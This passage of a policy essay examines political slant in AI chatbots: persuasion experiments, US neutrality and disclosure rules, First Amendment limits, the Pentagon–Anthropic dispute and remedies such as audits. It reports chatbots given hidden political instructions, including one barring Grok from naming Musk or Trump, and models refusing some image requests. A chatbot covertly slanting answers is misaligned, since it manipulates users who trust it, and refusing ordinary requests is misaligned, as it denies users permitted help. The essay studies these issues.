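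*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation for why suggestions work. Participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant suggested. A supporter of basic income who would have written about dignity might see a suggestion about efficiency, agree with it and write about efficiency instead. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, and its conclusions apply mainly to assistants with strong opinions. Still, the process doesn't require banning any words, and it resembles what Orwell feared from ready-made phrases.

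AI assistance can also make different people's writing more alike, an effect that *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) describes across cultures. People who write in similar styles can still hold different opinions, and spelling checkers and school essay templates also make prose more uniform. The risk to political debate is greater when an assistant supplies the arguments as well as the phrasing. Because rival models often lean the same way, people who use different assistants may still receive similar arguments.

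Readers of AI-assisted writing may get a false picture of what the public thinks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) treats distortion as a change in how readers perceive the writer. If thousands of constituents use AI to polish their letters to a legislator about basic income, the legislator may misjudge how strongly they feel or why, even if none of them has changed their mind.

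### From one session to years of use

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, while people may use chatbots for decades. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory experiments overstate the effect of a single message on the whole population because they guarantee that every participant receives it. The long-term effect also depends on whether small effects accumulate.

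Suppose a user reads one slanted answer about basic income each month, and each one moves the user's opinion by 0.14 standard deviations, as in Shu's experiment. If a third of the total shift survives from one month to the next, roughly as in Lin's, the shift levels off at about 0.21 after each answer and 0.07 just before the next. But the fading may slow down. In the experiment with debaters, 14 per cent of AI's effect remained after a median of ten months. If 14 per cent of every answer's effect were permanent, five years of monthly answers would leave a shift of about 1.2 standard deviations, more than three times the effect of the open debate on basic income.

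The higher figure is implausible, because it would be right only if the sixtieth answer persuaded as well as the first. People learn less from an argument they have already heard, and they hear the other side from friends, newspapers and opposing campaigns. In the covert experiment, the weekly surveys showed no sign of a growing effect. But participants received only two or three covert arguments on average over the eight weeks, which is too few to show what years of slanted answers would do. The long-term effect is probably much closer to 0.2 than to 1.2, though no experiment has run long enough to confirm this.

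The fading of a chatbot's influence over time offers less protection in elections, because a company that wanted to swing one could wait until the last few days to slant its answers. A shift of 1 percentage point would be enough to change the result of a very close race, if the effect is real and the company could push nearly all its users the same way.

The experiments also compare people who received slanted text with other people in the same society. If journalists and teachers picked up a slant from chatbots and passed it on, opinions in both groups would shift in the same direction and the comparison would not detect it. Nearly all the participants were adults, and most already had some opinion on the subject. The effect could be larger and last longer for a child who first hears about basic income from a chatbot, because the child has no earlier view.

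None of these studies measured whether people stop asking about subjects on which they expect a refusal. Researchers could test this on a platform like the one Velez and colleagues built, with a chatbot that openly refuses one group's political questions, leaves relevant facts out of its answers to a second group and answers a third group in full. After several months, they could compare what each group still asked about, what it knew and whether it had looked for answers elsewhere.

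## Rules that require neutrality or disclosure

A slanted answer seems to change most readers' views only a little, but a government can decide which chatbots to buy without proof of large effects. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has required the language models that federal agencies buy to be neutral. It has also proposed treating some hidden slants in consumer chatbots as deception.

| Measure | Date | Who must comply | Status in early December 2026 |
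|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14319 | 23 July 2025 | Federal agencies that buy language models | In force |
| Budget office memorandum M-26-04 | 11 December 2025 | The same agencies, except for national security systems | In force, but lapses in December 2027 unless renewed |
| Draft procurement clause | 6 March 2026, revised 17 June | Companies that supply or use language models under federal contracts | Apparently still a draft |
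| Federal Trade Commission policy statement | 1 July 2026 | Companies that market AI systems | Proposed, not final |

### The order and the images behind it

The White House's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) cites three incidents. In the best known, a model that the order does not name changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. The model was Google's Gemini, and Google stopped it from making pictures of people in February 2024, within days of the complaints spreading. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice-president at Google, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense.

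In the other two incidents, one model refused to produce images celebrating white people's achievements, and another said a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. OpenAI's Model Spec now requires the opposite answer to the misgendering question. The White House blames the historical images on training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Raghavan's account partly supports this, since Google had chosen to promote diversity but not to produce false pictures of the Founding Fathers.

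Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily find them.

A model that leans left only because its training text did would therefore comply with the neutrality principle, since nobody intended the lean. A company that does intend a slant can comply by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. Read literally, the principle is closer to a disclosure rule than to a demand for balanced answers. But the White House also singles out diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a "destructive" ideology. It defines DEI to include the suppression of facts about race or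 sex and the mere "incorporation" of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

### What sellers must hand over

Russell Vought, who runs the White House budget office, turned the order into instructions for agencies. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats both principles but leaves out the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask every seller for four things:

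- the usage policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Leading developers already publish most of this. An agency that wants more assurance, perhaps because the public will use the chatbot, can also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the results of bias tests such as mirrored prompts. Vought advises agencies not to demand model weights or other sensitive technical data.

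Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to write these requirements into their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's instructions, *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), are dated 8 May, about two months after the deadline. Contracts should allow an agency to dismiss a seller that refuses to correct a violation, but Vought sets no passing score and does not define "ideological". A seller could probably satisfy most agencies with documents alone, without changing its model's answers.

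The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, proposed something much tougher in March. Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the draft clause again named DEI as a forbidden dogma. It would have barred models from refusing government requests on the basis of the developer's policies. Officials could test a model without warning, using benchmarks they need not disclose and a standard nobody had defined. A seller that lost its contract for breaking the principles might have to pay for the system's removal.

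Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes substantial industry pushback. GSA left the clause out of its spring contract update and published a revised version on 17 June. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), the revision dropped a requirement to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes" but kept the neutrality principles and the government's right to use its own benchmarks. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) invited comments until 3 August, before any formal rulemaking. GSA does not appear to have issued a final clause since.

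### Hidden slant as false advertising

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would apply that ban to chatbots sold to the public. Under the FTC's usual test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. A company could fail this test if it advertised its chatbot as accurate but had secretly trained it to understate the cost of a tax cut.

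The FTC bases the expectation of accuracy on the companies' own marketing. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that the agency quotes xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". The law firm Steptoe adds that the FTC cites a developer's finding that, more than 90 per cent of the time, people accept AI answers without further checking.

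The proposal does not cover honest mistakes, though a company could still face liability for lying about how often its model makes them. A company can also avoid liability by telling users that its model puts some other aim ahead of what they asked for. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) warns that neither a line buried in the terms of service nor a single notice that later marketing contradicts would be enough.

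The instruction that stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as major spreaders of misinformation would fit this theory well. The FTC names no company as a target. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) objects that the agency has not identified one deceived consumer, and in *Chilling Political Dissent*, Calvert (2026) notes that all but one of the agency's examples are hypothetical.

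The theory is also hard to apply beyond factual questions. A chatbot's estimate of what a tax cut would cost can be more or less accurate, but taking a side on whether abortion should be legal doesn't necessarily sacrifice accuracy. PPC Land points out that the FTC doesn't explain how to distinguish routine safety tuning from ideological steering. An open refusal would deceive nobody, but a partial answer that omits a dangerous detail without saying so might need a disclosure.

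The FTC aims part of its proposal at Colorado. The state's original AI Act required companies to avoid outputs that could lead to unequal results for protected groups. After xAI sued and the Justice Department joined the case, legislators replaced the act in May 2026. The new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) explains that the replacement uses existing civil rights laws as its standard. The FTC still thinks companies might alter accurate outputs to avoid liability. It argues that doing so secretly would deceive customers, and that the federal ban on deception overrides conflicting state law.

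The FTC's exception weakens this argument. If clear disclosure prevents the deception, a company can alter its outputs, tell its customers and obey both laws. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) favours uniform national rules but knows of no state AI law that prevents a company from also complying with the FTC Act. Overriding Colorado's law would also have little effect on chatbots' political answers, because the law concerns decisions about jobs, loans and housing.

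The FTC took comments until 31 July and had not published a final statement by early December. Even a final version would create no new legal duty. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance.

### Why supporters want the rules

An agency that buys a chatbot to explain taxes can reasonably require that it not campaign for or against them, as it would of its staff. The White House presents the order as a limit on the government's own purchases and accepts that it should be "hesitant" to regulate models sold privately. Its complaint about slant also has some basis, because several leading models lean left when asked for a brief verdict.

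The best argument for a rule against secret slant in consumer chatbots is that it could address slant that users don't notice and that competition therefore cannot correct. ICLE cites Google's quick correction of Gemini as evidence that the market works, but anyone could see the error in Gemini's picture of a black George Washington. In Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, users rated a chatbot with hidden political instructions as slightly more biased but did not use it less.

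### Who judges neutrality

Critics object that these measures let whoever is in office decide what counts as neutral. EPIC and three allied groups asked GSA to remove the neutrality requirement altogether. They complain that the draft uses the terms "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how to measure them, then leaves the measuring to officials. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) similarly argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not install itself as "the arbiter of truth".

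The Brennan Center's *How Trump's AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) predicts that the pressure will also affect the public, because companies build consumer products on the same models they sell to agencies. It warns that a developer might train its model to deny climate change, and that a student would then get much the same answer as an official at the Environmental Protection Agency.

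The climate example is weaker than it looks because the order never mentions climate change, and a model that denied global warming would violate the order's truth-seeking principle as written. Race is a better test because the order names the ideas about race that it opposes.

Suppose someone asks an agency's chatbot why unemployment is higher among black Americans than among white Americans. It replies: "Researchers point to differences in schooling, location and criminal records, and to discrimination. In experiments where applications differed only in the applicant's name, employers more often called back applicants with typically white names. Some scholars call the overall pattern systemic racism, and others reject the term."

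An official who applied the truth-seeking principle should approve this reply, because the experiments are real and the last sentence accurately reports a disagreement. An official who applied the White House's definition of DEI could reject the reply for bringing in systemic racism, which the user had not mentioned. The developer could protect itself by deleting the last sentence, and perhaps the experiments too. But the definition also covers suppressing facts about race, so an official in a later administration could use it to reject the shortened reply.

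The intent requirement gives developers some protection, since an official would have to show that the company introduced the idea on purpose. But benchmarks measure answers, not intentions, so the critics are right about the procurement clause. They are less convincing about Vought's memorandum, which relies mostly on documents. GSA could meet much of their objection by publishing its scoring method and results and keeping only the questions secret, so that developers cannot train on them.

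It is unclear whether the order has already changed any answers. OpenAI and Anthropic published their bias tests soon after it, but they also had customers who wanted balanced chatbots.

### What the First Amendment allows

The US government has less freedom when it regulates chatbots than when it buys them. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media, the Supreme Court found that a state interferes with protected speech when it tries to change which views a platform includes in its main feed. ICLE argues that chatbots deserve the same protection because developers choose the training material and write rules for the answers. It also cites a New York federal court ruling that protected Baidu, a Chinese search engine accused of censoring pro-democracy speech. On this reasoning, Congress could not order ChatGPT to present both sides of the abortion debate.

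ICLE's argument is convincing for a developer's written rules but less convincing for a political lean that a model picked up from its training text without anyone choosing it. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands decisions to an AI tool. The case did not concern chatbots, so it leaves the question open.

Falsehood alone does not remove protection either. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the conviction of a man who had lied about receiving a military medal. The FTC therefore probably cannot punish a company merely because its chatbot gives a wrong political answer. It can punish misleading advertising, which has much weaker protection. It could act against a company that advertised a chatbot with "no political slant" and secretly trained it to favour one party, but not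 against a company that openly sold a socialist chatbot.

General claims of accuracy fall between these cases. ICLE points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all warn users that answers may be wrong. Those warnings are a good defence against complaints about mistakes, but they don't disclose that a company has slanted its answers on purpose.

As a customer, the government can decide what its own chatbots say, much as it decides what goes into its leaflets. But the Supreme Court held in 2013, in a case about grants to groups fighting AIDS, that the government cannot use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. Since 1996 the Court has also protected contractors from losing government work in retaliation for speaking on public issues. An agency can therefore require a neutral system prompt in the version of Claude its staff use, but it probably cannot cancel the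 contract because the public version criticised the president. The Brennan Center warns that companies might give in to a threat of cancellation anyway to avoid years of litigation.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic went to court in a dispute over limits on how the military could use Claude. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

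The courts have split. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

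Every developer that updates its own models has a similar ability, so the majority's reasoning could apply to other companies. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) places the March procurement clause in the aftermath of the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic". The draft forbade refusals based on a developer's policies, which would have given the government what it wanted from Anthropic in every contract that included the clause. The dispute shows developers how much a disagreement with the government can harm them, though this one was not about Claude's political answers.

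### Remedies that prescribe no viewpoint

Some remedies can expose a slant, or let users avoid it, without an official deciding which answers are neutral.

| Remedy | What it would reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Published model rules and system prompts | A deliberate instruction, such as the one that protected Musk and Trump | Habits from training, such as Grok 4's searches for Musk's views |
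| Notice of government requests | A restriction that an official asked for | Changes a company makes before anyone asks |
| Independent audits | A slant in the answers, whatever its cause | Subjects nobody tests and private accounts nobody can see |
| A choice between settings | How much an answer depends on the default | A slant that all the settings share |

Publishing the rules and prompts is the easiest remedy. Companies could leave out details that would help someone get around a weapons filter. The main weakness is that outsiders can't easily check whether the published prompt is the one in use. The FTC could help without judging anyone's politics, because a company that publishes a false prompt has made a false factual claim about its product.

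Disclosing government requests, as the Oversight Board recommends and Calvert supports, would address the fear of state control more directly. Vought's memorandum lets agencies ask sellers about changes made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", which would expose a change made for Beijing, Brussels or Colorado, but not one made for the White House. A useful disclosure rule would include the government that wrote it, and would cover informal requests as well as laws. Even then, it could not reveal that a company had guessed what officials wanted, and the law might keep some requests secret.

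Independent audits are the best way to catch unannounced changes, provided that auditors keep old answers. Suppose a chatbot gives one-sided answers to 10 per cent of political questions in January, and its owner raises that share by one percentage point a month. An auditor who compared each month with the previous one would need about 15,000 answers a month for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. By June the share would be 15 per cent, and an auditor who compared June with January would need only about 700 answers from each month for the same chance. (Both figures assume independent answers and the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm.) At $20 per million output tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5, 700 answers of 500 words would cost about $10.

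Testing the consumer products is the expensive part of an audit because it requires real accounts or the company's cooperation. Auditors must also choose the questions and decide what counts as one-sided. But several groups with different politics can audit the same chatbot and publish their methods, whereas a contractor has to satisfy the government's benchmark.

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and civic debate, and to pay for an independent audit every year. It does not prescribe which political answers they give. These duties apply to a chatbot only if it counts as such a service or forms part of one, as AI summaries in a large search engine probably do.

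A choice between settings would give users some control but wouldn't tell them what anyone had changed. One setting might give a brief verdict and another the main arguments on each side. Most people would probably keep the default, so the company would still decide what they read. If the settings were "liberal" and "conservative", many users would choose the one that agreed with them and be flattered, as in the third imagined tax-cut case. A button that showed the best opposing argument beside any answer would avoid that, and would work even for people who never opened the settings.
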